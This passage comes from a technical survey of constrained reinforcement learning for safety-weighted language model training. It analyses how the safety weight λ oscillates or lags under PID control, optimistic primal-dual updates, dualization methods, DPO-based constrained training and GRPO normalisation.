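Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the standard method. The derivative term responds only to rising costs, so it never impedes a reduction in costs.

Suppose the limit is 25 and cost is 45, 40, 30 and 25 over four iterations. With $K_I = 0.01$ alone, λ is 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40, so it is highest when cost reaches the limit, and cost keeps falling below it. Adding $K_P = 0.02$ changes λ to 0.60, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40, so the penalty is strongest early and weakens as cost approaches the limit.

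Stooke and colleagues also analysed the motion in continuous time. With the proportional term included, the policy's parameters θ follow the equation of an oscillator with friction:

$$\ddot\theta + \bigl(A + K_P \nabla v \nabla v^\top\bigr)\dot\theta + K_I\, v\, \nabla v = 0.$$

The bracketed term acts as friction. The matrix $A$, which measures the curvature of $\lambda J_C - J_R$, may contribute little or none, but the proportional term can never reduce the friction.

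The experiments tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot moves towards goals and incurs a cost for touching hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Training ran for up to 40 million steps, or about 3,000 updates of λ at the batch size used.

With integral control alone, costs in most tasks oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. Raising $K_I$ made the oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but it also lowered the reward. At $K_I = 0.1$, λ jumped between values that gave almost no weight to cost and values that gave almost no weight to reward. Adding a proportional term of 0.25 or 1 improved results over a wide range of settings. On one four-legged robot task with a cost limit of 50, it reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for $K_I$ above $10^{-4}$, and rewards stayed fairly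 high for $K_I$ below $10^{-1}$. In all four tasks where $K_I$ was varied, the total violation over training fell for settings below $10^{-1}$. Each setting had four runs.

A separate experiment multiplied all rewards by 0.1 or 10. The best λ changes by the same factor, so the same controller settings behave very differently at each scale. Rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient made training nearly identical across the three reward scales. A learned reward model's scores have no natural unit, so λ settings that work for one language model may not suit another.

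The baseline that oscillated already had separate critics and the division by 1 + λ, so oscillation doesn't require lag in a mixed critic. A mixed critic would probably have made the fix less effective, though, because its predictions follow a slow average of past weights. With κ = 0.05, a swing in λ that repeats every 20 updates would appear in the predictions at only 16% of its size, so much of the fast response that the proportional term adds would not reach the policy through the critic. This supports Stooke and colleagues' stated reason for separate critics, that λ "may change rapidly", but they didn't test it.

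Their critics weren't fully separate either, since both shared parameters with the policy. A change in λ could still disturb them by changing the policy's gradient, which updates the shared features.

### Separate critics in video games

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments that trained game characters to reach a goal while following rules such as staying out of lava. The first experiments used fixed penalties for breaking the rules, with seven possible values for each rule. With two rules, 2 of 49 runs produced a character that followed both and performed well, while none of the 343 runs with three rules succeeded.

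They then let the weights adjust and gave the reward and each rule an independent critic so that changes in scale wouldn't affect the critics. They didn't train a mixed critic for comparison.

One experiment shows how separate critics can still fail. The character had to obey an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for the first 7.5 million steps and a feasible rule for the last 2.5 million. The weight on the rule kept growing, the critics' loss diverged and performance collapsed. The paper attributes the failure to increasingly large policy updates. The critics' targets depended on a policy that was changing faster and faster, even though they didn't contain the weight.

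Training stayed stable when the researchers passed the weights through a softmax, which makes the weights on the reward and the rules add up to one. With a single rule whose weight is $r$ times the reward's, the two weights are $1/(1+r)$ and $r/(1+r)$, which is the same as dividing by 1 + λ.

In preliminary experiments, the weights overshot significantly when they were updated very often on a large set of samples, many of them from older policies. They kept changing in response to violations that the current policy no longer committed. In the smaller of their two game worlds, the researchers settled on one weight update for every ten policy updates, using only the latest 2,000 steps. Constrained RLHF recipes that update their multipliers many times on one set of responses could overshoot in a similar way.

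When given five rules at once, the character obeyed all of them but never learned to reach the goal. Adding success at the main task as a further constraint fixed this.

### Tuning the weight by the critic's error

In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) kept a mixed critic and changed how fast λ moves. Their base algorithm, D4PG, computes the policy's gradient from the critic's predictions without using observed scores, so an error in the critic reaches the policy in full, much as it would at $g = 0$.

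The algorithm learns from a store of up to a million past steps. It keeps each step's reward and cost separate and combines them with the latest λ whenever it uses that step. The critic's parameters, however, still reflect earlier values of λ.

Their method, MetaL, updates λ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha_1 e^{a}\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

and also learns the number $a$, which sets the speed. After updating λ and the critic, it measures the critic's squared error on data it held back, and moves $a$ in the direction that would have made this error smaller. For a small critic learning rate, the change in $a$ has the same sign as

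$$\delta \cdot c \cdot (J_C - d),$$

where $c$ is the cost at a step and δ is the critic's target minus its prediction.

If the critic lags, so that its predictions reflect an older weight $\tilde\lambda$, then δ averages $-(\lambda - \tilde\lambda)\,c$, ignoring the delay in the copy of the critic that computes the targets. When cost is above the limit and λ is rising, δ is negative and the violation is positive, so the rule lowers $a$. When cost is below the limit and λ is falling, both signs flip and $a$ falls again. Lag therefore slows changes in λ in both directions, which gives the critic time to catch up. Calian and colleagues don't describe the rule this way, and other errors in the critic also affect $a$. In their example of a constraint the robot could meet, $a$ rose at first, while violations were large.

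They tested MetaL on four simulated robots, with three thresholds and four levels of difficulty for each and eight seeds throughout. These are the averages:

| Method | Reward (maximum 1,000) | Average violation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 684 | 0.17 |
| Standard moving weight | 648 | 0.17 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 |

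Calian and colleagues scored each method by its reward minus 1,000 times its violation. MetaL scored 678, the fixed weight of 0.1 scored 641, and the standard moving weight scored 479. The ranking depends on the factor of 1,000, because MetaL exceeded the limit by more than the standard moving weight did and would score below it if violations counted about four times as much.

A more accurate critic may explain part of MetaL's advantage, but probably not most of it. When no policy could meet the constraints, the standard method kept raising λ and lost reward, while MetaL's learning rate shrank almost to zero and λ settled. On the easiest constraints, the two methods performed about equally. If the critic's lag were the main problem, MetaL should have helped there too.

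### Setting the weight from observed costs

A separate cost critic makes it possible to update λ from predicted costs without waiting for complete episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* found that bias in these predictions kept robots from learning safe policies, and that standard techniques for reducing the bias didn't help. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. It attributes the bias to the limited view from the robot's camera, the use of old data, and training targets built from the critic's own next prediction.

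Discounting adds another problem. The cost critic discounted future costs by a factor of 0.995 per decision, while the limit of 25 applied to the undiscounted total. If a robot spread a cost of 25 evenly over an episode of 500 decisions, even a perfect critic would predict only about 9 at the start. An algorithm that compared this prediction with 25 would classify the robot as well within its limit.

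After the researchers switched to observed costs, which the later constrained RLHF experiments on GPT-2 also used, nearly all the policies were safe across six Safety Gym tasks with three seeds each. The four-legged robot ended slightly above the limit. Tripling the learning rate for λ made it safer but lowered its reward, so the result still depended on how fast λ changed.

### When the final policy keeps swinging

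Averaging over several runs can hide oscillation. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The average over random seeds looked stable, but a single run swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met it. The quality of the final policy depended on when training stopped.

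Convergence guarantees for such methods often cover only the average over the run, because the individual steps can move away from the solution. For example, suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ while the other chooses $y$ to maximise it, as the policy and the multiplier do near a solution. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size η, their squared distance from it grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step, so with η = 0.1 it doubles about every 70 steps. Averaging a neural network's parameters over the run doesn't solve the problem, because the averaged network may not behave like the average of the policies.

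ReLOAD uses optimistic updates, which replace each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the multiplier this gives

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\, v_k + \eta\,(v_k - v_{k-1})\bigr).$$

If we ignore the floor at zero, the last terms add up over the run to η times the latest violation. The update is therefore PID control with equal proportional and integral gains and no derivative term.

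Moskovitz and colleagues proved that making only one of the two players optimistic doesn't guarantee that the final policy converges. Their proof doesn't rule out convergence with stronger proportional control. In the $xy$ example with small steps, we find that the squared distance eventually changes by a factor of about $1 + \eta(K_I - K_P)$ per step. This distance shrinks when $K_P$ is larger than $K_I$, as it was in Stooke and colleagues' experiments, and barely changes when the two are equal.

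In five robot tasks chosen because standard methods oscillate on them, ReLOAD earned the best combined score for reward and violations, ahead of PID control. It also beat a fixed weight set to the average of the weights that the standard method had learned. Even the right fixed weight can fail because it may make two different behaviours, such as walking and lying down, equally good. The solution may then require a particular mixture of the two, which a fixed weight does not determine.

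They also revisited Calian and colleagues' tasks and found that the thresholds were extreme enough to avoid oscillation. MetaL's results therefore provide little evidence about cases in which λ has to settle at a moderate value.

Optimistic updates wouldn't help a lagging mixed critic much. ReLOAD doubles the current value prediction and subtracts the previous one, which projects the critic forward by one update, so a critic that is 20 updates behind would still be 19 behind. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) has since extended optimistic updates to language models.

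### Giving the critic more information

Another approach is to change the critic's inputs. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) removes the multiplier. It treats the limit as a budget, gives the policy and the critic the remaining amount as an input, and imposes a large fixed penalty once the budget runs out. The reward no longer contains a changing weight, so the critic's estimates can't lag behind one. The method also aims to keep every episode within the limit, not only the average.

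Giving the critic the remaining budget suits language models poorly. If the cost model scores only finished responses, this budget stays the same until the last token, so it provides no useful information. The method also assumes that costs are never negative, whereas Safe RLHF assigns negative costs to harmless responses.

Sootla and colleagues mention earlier work from 2021 that kept the multiplier but added it to the state. A mixed critic that received λ as an input could in principle learn $V_R - \lambda V_C$ for every λ and adjust at once when λ changed, but it would first need training on enough different values of λ.

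### A test of the critic alone

The robot and game experiments do not settle which critic design is better. Stooke and colleagues and the Ubisoft researchers gave plausible reasons for using separate critics but no measurements to support them. Calian and colleagues varied how fast the weight changed but kept the critic design fixed. A cleaner experiment would have two stages.

In the first stage, a policy trains normally with separate critics while a mixed critic learns from the same batches without influencing the policy, so the policy and λ follow the same path for both designs. At chosen points, the experimenter runs the policy many times from the same states to estimate their true values. If both designs learn at the same rate, the mixed prediction minus the combined separate predictions should equal the lag times the expected cost, or $(\Delta/\kappa)V_C$ when λ moves steadily. Plotting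 this difference against expected cost would measure the lag directly, even though both designs also trail the changing policy.

In the second stage, each critic trains its own policy, with networks of the same size and equally careful tuning. The experimenter repeats this with λ frozen, changing slowly and changing quickly, and with $g$ at 0.95 and 1. Freezing λ should remove the difference due to lag. Setting $g = 1$ should remove nearly all of the lag's effect on the policy's average gradient, apart from its interaction with clipping. If separate critics still did better under both conditions, something other than lag would have to be the cause, such as their larger number of parameters.

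The first stage matters because final results vary widely between runs. With eight runs per design, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between designs only if that difference were at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs.

### What carries over to language models

The findings about oscillation carry over best to language models because they depend on how the policy and λ respond to each other, not on anything specific to robots. The findings about critics need more adjustment.

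Lag matters less when a cost soon follows the choice that caused it, as when a Safety Gym robot touches a hazard. With the $g$ of 0.97 that Stooke and colleagues used, a mixed critic would supply 26% of the weight on a collision ten steps after a choice, but 95% of the weight on a language model's cost 100 tokens after one.

D4PG and the algorithms in the Ubisoft and camera experiments improve the policy entirely through the critic's predictions. PPO relies on the critic much less when $g$ is at or near 1, so problems with critics in those experiments may overstate the risk for a language model trained using PPO with such a $g$.

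The constrained RLHF experiments on GPT-2 ran for 100 rounds of sampling, while those in Safety Gym ran for about 3,000 iterations. A short run may end during the first overshoot, before any cycle is visible. Theory about long-run averages is then of little use, and the starting value of λ matters more.

Stooke and colleagues' robots began with random networks, whereas language model developers often start the value head from a trained reward model, which was not trained on the cost. If that value head were used as a mixed critic, it would begin with $\tilde\lambda = 0$. When λ starts at 1, as in two rounds of Safe RLHF, the lag is therefore already 1 before λ changes. Separate critics could avoid this initial error by starting from the reward model and the cost model.

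The KL penalty gives language models a source of damping that the $xy$ example lacks. Adding a curvature of $b$ to the policy's side of that example changes the growth factor to $1 - \eta b + \eta^2$ for $b$ below 2, so the players spiral inwards whenever $b$ is larger than $\eta$. The KL penalty adds this kind of curvature, although a small $\beta$ may not add enough to stop the oscillation quickly. It also gives each fixed $\lambda$ a single best policy, which removes the ties that can make a fixed weight fail on a robot. A well-chosen fixed weight could therefore work much better for a language model than it did in the ReLOAD experiments.

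## Language model experiments that move, damp or freeze the safety weight

Language model researchers have compared moving safety weights with fixed ones, damped changes in the weight λ, and designed methods that keep it fixed while the policy trains. None of these experiments measured the critic's error, but they show what else can go wrong when the weight moves.

### Seven fixed weights

To test whether the weight needs to change during training, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model. The two smallest and three largest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but improved them less than Safe RLHF did.

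The fixed-weight runs probably differed from Safe RLHF in the critic as well as the weight. They combined reward and cost into one score, $R - \nu C$, where ν is the fixed weight. Ordinary PPO would use one value head for that score, whereas Safe RLHF uses two.

| | One value head | Two value heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Probably the seven comparison runs | Not tested |
| Moving weight | Not tested | Safe RLHF |

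The safety weight would lag only if a moving weight were combined with a single value head. Neither tested combination has both, so Safe RLHF's better results are not evidence for or against lag.

The strength of the KL penalty may also have differed between Safe RLHF and the fixed-weight runs. Safe RLHF divides the combined score by 1 + λ but keeps the KL strength at 0.05. If the fixed-weight runs used the standard penalty of 0.1 and did not divide the score, their KL strength on the same scale was 0.1/(1 + ν), which is 0.05 at ν = 1 but about 0.001 at ν = 100. The models with large weights may have over-optimised harmlessness partly because this weaker penalty let them move further from the original model.

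A more informative control would train a new model with λ fixed from the start at the value where it settled in a Safe RLHF run. If the two models performed equally well, the benefit of the moving weight would come from finding a good value. If the Safe RLHF model were better, the path λ took would matter as well. The seven fixed weights can't distinguish these explanations, because the best value could lie between two of them.

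A moving weight also needs a more informative cost model. With a fixed weight, the cost model only has to rank responses correctly, because adding a constant to every cost changes nothing. Adjusting λ also requires a threshold for acceptable average cost. Dai and colleagues therefore trained their cost model on safe and unsafe labels as well as rankings, and they note that without the labels their method would reduce to a fixed weight.

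### Why the policy and the weight circle each other

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* addresses the outward spiral from the $xy$ example, which can occur even with perfect value estimates. Let the policy $x$ now maximise $\sigma x y$ and the multiplier $y$ minimise it, where σ is the strength of the link between them. With simultaneous gradient steps of size α,

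$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\sigma\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha\sigma\, x_t.$$

Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the cross terms:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\alpha^2\sigma^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}$ at every step. With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, that is about 0.5% per step, which compounds to a 145-fold increase after 1,000 steps. The pair also turns by 5.7 degrees per step, so it completes a circle about every 63 steps. With smaller steps, the distance still grows, but more slowly.

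The order of the updates matters, though. If $x$ moves first and $y$ responds to the new $x$, the pair keeps circling at roughly the same distance. The paper's general description of constrained RLHF uses this order, since it updates the policy and then measures the new policy's cost to update λ. Its spiral example therefore overstates the instability of the algorithm it is meant to illustrate.

The proposed remedy is optimistic updates, which this algorithm carries out by forecasting each player's next move. It keeps a main policy and a main weight, and each step has four parts:

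1. Forecast the next policy, using the previous forecast of the weight.
2. Forecast the next weight, using the cost of the previous forecast policy.
3. Update the main policy, using the forecast weight.
4. Update the main weight, using the cost of the forecast policy.

For the weight, this produces the same correction that ReLOAD uses. Let $g_t$ be the constraint violation of the forecast policy at step $t$. The main weight moves by $\alpha g_t$, and the next forecast adds another $\alpha g_t$ to it. The previous forecast had added $\alpha g_{t-1}$. From one forecast to the next, the weight therefore moves by

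$$\alpha g_t + \alpha\,(g_t - g_{t-1}) = \alpha\,(2g_t - g_{t-1}).$$

If the violation falls from 3 to 1, the corrected gradient is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. The weight starts to fall while the violation is still positive, because the violation is on course to drop below zero. When both players use corrected gradients in the example above, the distance from the solution shrinks about 160-fold over 1,000 steps.

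### The two-response example

The paper illustrates the method with one prompt and two responses. One has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and the other has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. Average cost stays at or below zero if the policy picks the more harmful response at most 30% of the time. The reference model picks it exactly 30% of the time, so the reference model is already the best policy. The correct weight is 1, which gives both responses a combined score of 0.3.

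The optimistic method converged with a KL strength of 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both players. The standard method kept oscillating. We can check how much of the difference comes from optimism by calculating how a small error changes near the solution, assuming natural-gradient steps for the policy.

| Update rule | Change in the error per step |
|---|---|
| Standard, policy and weight together | Grows by 2.3% |
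| Standard, policy first | Shrinks by 1.5% |
| Optimistic for both | Shrinks by 5.8% |
| Standard for the policy, then optimistic for the weight | Shrinks by 5.4% |

Either updating the policy first or using smaller steps is enough to stop the divergence. Standard simultaneous updates converge in this example when both step sizes are below about 0.24, because the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Optimism allows larger steps and speeds up convergence, but the example doesn't show that constrained RLHF needs it to converge. Almost all of the benefit remains when only the weight's update is optimistic.

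### The last-iterate theorem

The theorem covers an idealised version of the method, which finds the exact best policy at each update instead of training a network. It makes three assumptions:

- Some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.
- All reward and cost scores lie within a range of $\pm R_{\max}$.
- The reference model gives every possible response a probability above some positive minimum.

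For one constraint and a suitable step size, the main policy $\hat\pi_t$ and weight $\hat\lambda_t$ then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi_t)\bigr] + (\lambda^* - \hat\lambda_t)^2 \;\le\; B\,\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad \rho = \max\!\left(\frac{3R_{\max}}{3R_{\max}+\beta},\; \frac{R_{\max}}{2R_{\max}+\beta},\; \frac{50}{63}\right),$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\lambda^*$ are the solution and $B$ depends on the starting point. The bound applies to the final model rather than to an average over the run.

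The rate depends on the KL penalty β. If scores range up to 10 and β is 0.1, ρ is about 0.997 and the bound halves every 208 steps. As β approaches zero, ρ approaches 1 and the guarantee disappears.

For a policy with adjustable parameters, the paper proves convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution, assuming that each actual policy update stays within a fixed distance of the exact one. The bound multiplies the resulting error per step by up to $2/(1-\rho)$, which is about 600 in the same example. The paper says large enough batches can make the update errors arbitrarily small. This is true of sampling noise, but larger batches alone don't remove the systematic error from a mixed critic that lags behind λ.

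### The 7-billion-parameter experiment

The researchers then trained Alpaca-7B using Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models and about 27,000 prompts. They chose large steps to make the standard method unstable. The policy and the critic both had a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, which is about 5 times Safe RLHF's rate for the policy and 10 times its rate for the critic. The step size for ln λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF. At λ = 1, a violation of 1 would raise λ to about 1.65 in one standard update.

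Under these conditions, the optimistic version met the safety constraint while keeping its reward competitive, and the standard version ended with worse safety. After training, the reward and cost models also rated the optimistic version's responses as more helpful and safer than the standard version's. Those models had also supplied the training signal, so their ratings can't show whether people would prefer the responses.

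The experiment used the theorem's corrected gradient only to update ln λ, while the policy took ordinary PPO steps. The two-response example suggests that correcting only that update could be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. The step size is also far from the theorem's example setting, which would be about 0.03 on λ itself for scores up to 10.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing only the weight's update can stabilize a run with very large steps. It doesn't show how often runs with ordinary settings need this change. It also doesn't show that the critic caused the standard method's instability, because the researchers didn't report critic error. A critic learning rate ten times higher than usual could cause instability even with a steady λ.

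### Finding the weight before training the policy

Another way to avoid circling is to choose λ before training the policy. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name one-shot dualization. It relies on the closed form of the best policy for a fixed λ. Substituting that policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\;\mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right] + \lambda d.$$

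This function is convex, so an ordinary downhill search finds its minimum. In the two-response example, $D$ falls from 0.94 at λ = 0 to its minimum of 0.30 at λ = 1, then rises to 0.58 at λ = 2. No policy trains during the search, so policy updates cannot make λ oscillate. The search can use responses sampled from the reference model, giving more weight to those with high combined scores. The policy then trains once at the chosen λ.

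The one-shot method trains the policy at this λ with direct preference optimization (DPO), a supervised method that raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. λ stays fixed during policy training, and DPO uses no value head, so there is no critic that could lag behind λ.

However, the chosen λ is correct only for the ideal policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* argues that a neural network may not reach that policy. The trained model can then miss the safety limit, and nothing adjusts λ to correct it. Estimating $D$ can also be difficult when β is small. Suppose the combined scores of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, and β is 0.1. The weights on the sampled responses then vary so much that 10,000 responses give about as much information as one sampled directly from the ideal policy.

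Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, compared a one-shot model trained at λ = 3.2 with several others, using Safe RLHF's reward and cost models to rate the responses. The one-shot model scored below their method on both test sets. They note that the one-shot guarantee assumes that the best policy under the learned cost model satisfies the true constraint, an assumption that is hard to verify.

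### Adjusting the weight between training runs

Botong Zhang and colleagues extended this approach in 2025 with a multi-shot method, which trains the policy close to its optimum at one λ, measures its cost, adjusts λ and trains again. This method comes closest to meeting the theorems' requirement that the policy settle while λ stays fixed. It also adjusts λ using the trained network's cost rather than an ideal policy's.

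Like the one-shot method, this one uses DPO and so has no value head. If a developer used PPO with a mixed critic, the critic would lag after each change in λ but would have time to catch up.

Every adjustment of λ requires another round of training, which adds computation. The training problem is also non-convex, so each round finds only an approximate optimum. Zhang and colleagues' theory is about the resulting gap between the trained policy and the ideal one.

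Large steps can make λ overshoot even if each round finds the best policy exactly, with no delay. In the two-response example, average cost near the solution falls by about 4.2 per unit increase in λ. A step size of 0.6 therefore moves λ by 0.6 × 4.2 = 2.52 times its distance from the solution, so it lands 1.52 times as far away on the other side. λ settles only if the step size is below about 0.48.

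### Constrained training with preference pairs

Du and colleagues also use DPO, but their algorithm needs neither a separate reward model nor a cost model to train the policy. It first uses DPO on helpfulness comparisons to train a model $\pi_r$. A second stage uses pairs in which people judged one response, $y_h$, more harmful than the other, $y_s$. After cancelling terms in the published loss, we can write the loss for one pair as

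$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s)}{\pi_r(y_s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h)}{\pi_r(y_h)}\right]\right),$$

where σ is now the sigmoid function. This is the standard DPO loss for preferring the safer response, with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ as the strength of the KL penalty. Raising λ lets the model move further from the helpful model to avoid harm. The loss contains no value head, so critic lag is impossible even if λ changes.

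In the full algorithm, people label sampled responses as safe or unsafe after each round of training, and the estimated cost determines the next λ. Du and colleagues prove that reward and constraint violation approach their ideal values as the number of rounds and the amount of data grow. However, the guarantee applies to a policy chosen at random from all rounds. Half of the policies could have a cost of 1 and half a cost of −1, and the average cost would still be zero. The error from limited preference data also grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs, which is so large for a language model that the bound is of little use for a real training run.

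Because repeated human labelling is expensive, the experiments used two simpler versions. One kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other started from the model trained at λ = 2 and adjusted λ using a published cost model. Less than an hour of further training on four GPUs improved the results significantly.

This is useful evidence that a moving weight can work well when there is no critic. It doesn't isolate the benefit of moving the weight, because the adaptive model also trained for longer and used an additional cost model. Training the λ = 2 model for the same time without changing λ would have shown how much the extra training contributed.

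Both versions outperformed every other method in the comparison on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On Safe RLHF's own test prompts, they scored below its third-round model. That model had benefited from three rounds of human feedback and from prompts researchers wrote to expose its weaknesses, so the result doesn't show that PPO is better than DPO. But Du and colleagues' fixed-weight version needs much less compute and trains on a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, which they say is too little for Safe RLHF.

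### A fixed penalty that switches on and off

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps PPO but replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty on cost above the limit:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\theta)-d\bigr).$$

The method removes the update rule for λ, but the weight on cost in the policy gradient still changes. It is λ when average cost is above the limit and zero when average cost is below it. If keeping cost at the limit takes an average weight of 1.5 and the fixed penalty is 10, the penalty must be active in about 15% of updates. A mixed critic could not track these jumps. With a small κ, its predictions would reflect a weight near the average of 1.5. The researchers kept Safe RLHF's main policy training setup, which has separate critics, so this problem should not arise.

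The paper's theorem is that the best policy for this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most ε if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$. The best policy for the objective must score at least as well on it as the best policy that obeys the limit, which incurs no penalty. The first policy's penalty therefore cannot exceed the extra reward it earns. But if rewards range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the extra reward can be as large as $2R_{\max}$, so the weight may need to be twice the stated value.

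For rewards up to 10 and an allowed excess of 0.01, that means a weight of 2,000. The researchers instead used a moderate weight, chosen by trying several values. This can be enough, because if training could find the best policy exactly, any weight above the shadow price at the limit would keep average cost within the limit. But the developer doesn't know the shadow price in advance, and with a weight below it, the penalty would stay on and the policy would settle above the limit. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, which PPO can't guarantee.

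Human evaluators compared responses to 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the models into giving harmful answers. They judged the new model less harmful than Safe RLHF in 677 cases and more harmful in 455, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, the new model won 602 comparisons and lost 503, with 67 ties. Counting ties as half a win, it beat Safe RLHF in about 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. With the same counting, it beat SACPO, which uses a fixed weight and no value head, in 51.9% for harmlessness and 60.0% for helpfulness.

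Some of the larger reported gains depend on the judge. The new cost model, which had also supplied the new model's training signal, classified 106 of the new model's 120 responses to adversarial prompts as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that tests for both unsafe answers and needless refusals, people judged 416 of the new model's responses appropriate and 400 of Safe RLHF's.

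The researchers replaced both the penalty and the cost model. They trained the new cost model on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, without any rankings. Either change could explain the improvement. Separating their effects would require training Safe RLHF with the new cost model and the fixed penalty with the old one.

### Telling three kinds of instability apart

Critic lag, circling and noisy cost estimates can each make a run with a moving weight unstable. Fixing λ removes all three, so comparing fixed and moving weights can't show which of them caused the instability.

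| Cause | When it can occur | How to recognise it | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic lag | A mixed critic and a moving weight | Prediction error grows with expected cost and fades once λ stops moving | Use separate critics |
| Circling | λ and the policy respond to each other | Regular swings, with λ trailing cost by about a quarter of a cycle | Damp λ or take smaller steps |
| Noisy cost estimates | λ depends on a sample of responses | Irregular changes in λ that shrink with larger samples | Score more responses before updating λ |

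For example, if individual costs have a standard deviation of 4, the average of 64 responses has a standard error of 0.5. Noise alone then typically moves λ by 0.25 per update with a step size of 0.5, or by 0.02 with a step size of 0.04. The optimistic correction makes the movement per update about 2.2 times larger, because it subtracts the previous estimate from twice the latest one. The extra noise doesn't build up, since each update partly cancels the previous correction.

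The causes can also reinforce one another. The two-response example converges when the policy is updated before λ but diverges when both are updated together, only because λ is then updated using a policy that is one update older. Safe RLHF's moving average of costs and a mixed critic both add the same kind of delay, so smoothing the cost estimates could make circling worse when steps are large.

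To isolate critic lag, a developer could record every value of λ during an unstable run and replay that sequence in two new runs, one with a mixed critic and one with separate critics. The weight would then change in the same way in both runs regardless of what the policy did, which would break the loop that causes circling and keep new noise in the cost estimates from reaching λ. The policies would still respond to the recorded swings, but any difference between the two designs that recurred across repeats would have to come from the critics. A second pair of runs with λ frozen, as in the two-stage test of critics, would separate lag from other differences between the designs.

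## Training without a value head and the effect of normalisation

A mixed critic lags behind the safety weight λ, and even separate critics can estimate the value of partial responses incorrectly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids both problems by removing the value head. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to train a language model on mathematics, and developers now use it widely to train models to reason. However, the way GRPO rescales scores causes a different problem when the safety weight changes.

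### The group average as a baseline

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, commonly 8 or 16. Response $i$ has reward $R_i$, cost $C_i$ and combined score $S_i = R_i - \lambda C_i$. Every token in the response receives the same advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar S}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\bar S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's combined scores. The policy update then works as in PPO.

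The baseline $\bar S = \bar R - \lambda \bar C$ uses the current λ and the policy's latest responses, so it can't lag behind changes in either. If λ changes while a batch is still in use, the trainer can recombine the stored rewards and costs with the new λ.

The group average includes the response's own score, although a baseline shouldn't depend on the choice it judges. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless, because

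$$S_i - \bar S = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(S_i - b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the average score of the other responses. The factor in front only changes the step size. The average of a few responses is noisy, but not very: with eight responses, this noise raises the mean squared advantage by one seventh, or 14%, compared with knowing the prompt's true average score.

GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a response. It therefore loses detail that a value head can provide, such as whether the response had already gone wrong by token 50.

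Without a critic, only the policy and λ need different learning speeds. Tessler and colleagues' first theorem covers this case if λ learns more slowly than the policy. The theorem also requires the policy to follow the gradient of $R - \lambda C$, but dividing by $\sigma_S$ changes that gradient.

### A divisor that contains the safety weight

With a single reward, dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick worked out the effect for answers that are either right or wrong. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, subtracting the average alone trains it to raise $p$. With large groups, also dividing by the standard deviation trains it to raise $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. One percentage point of improvement then counts about 2.3 times as much on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Both quantities rise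 with $p$, so the best answer to each prompt stays the same. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) likewise finds that GRPO optimises "a monotone rescaling" of the probability of a correct answer.

With a reward and a cost, the divisor depends on λ:

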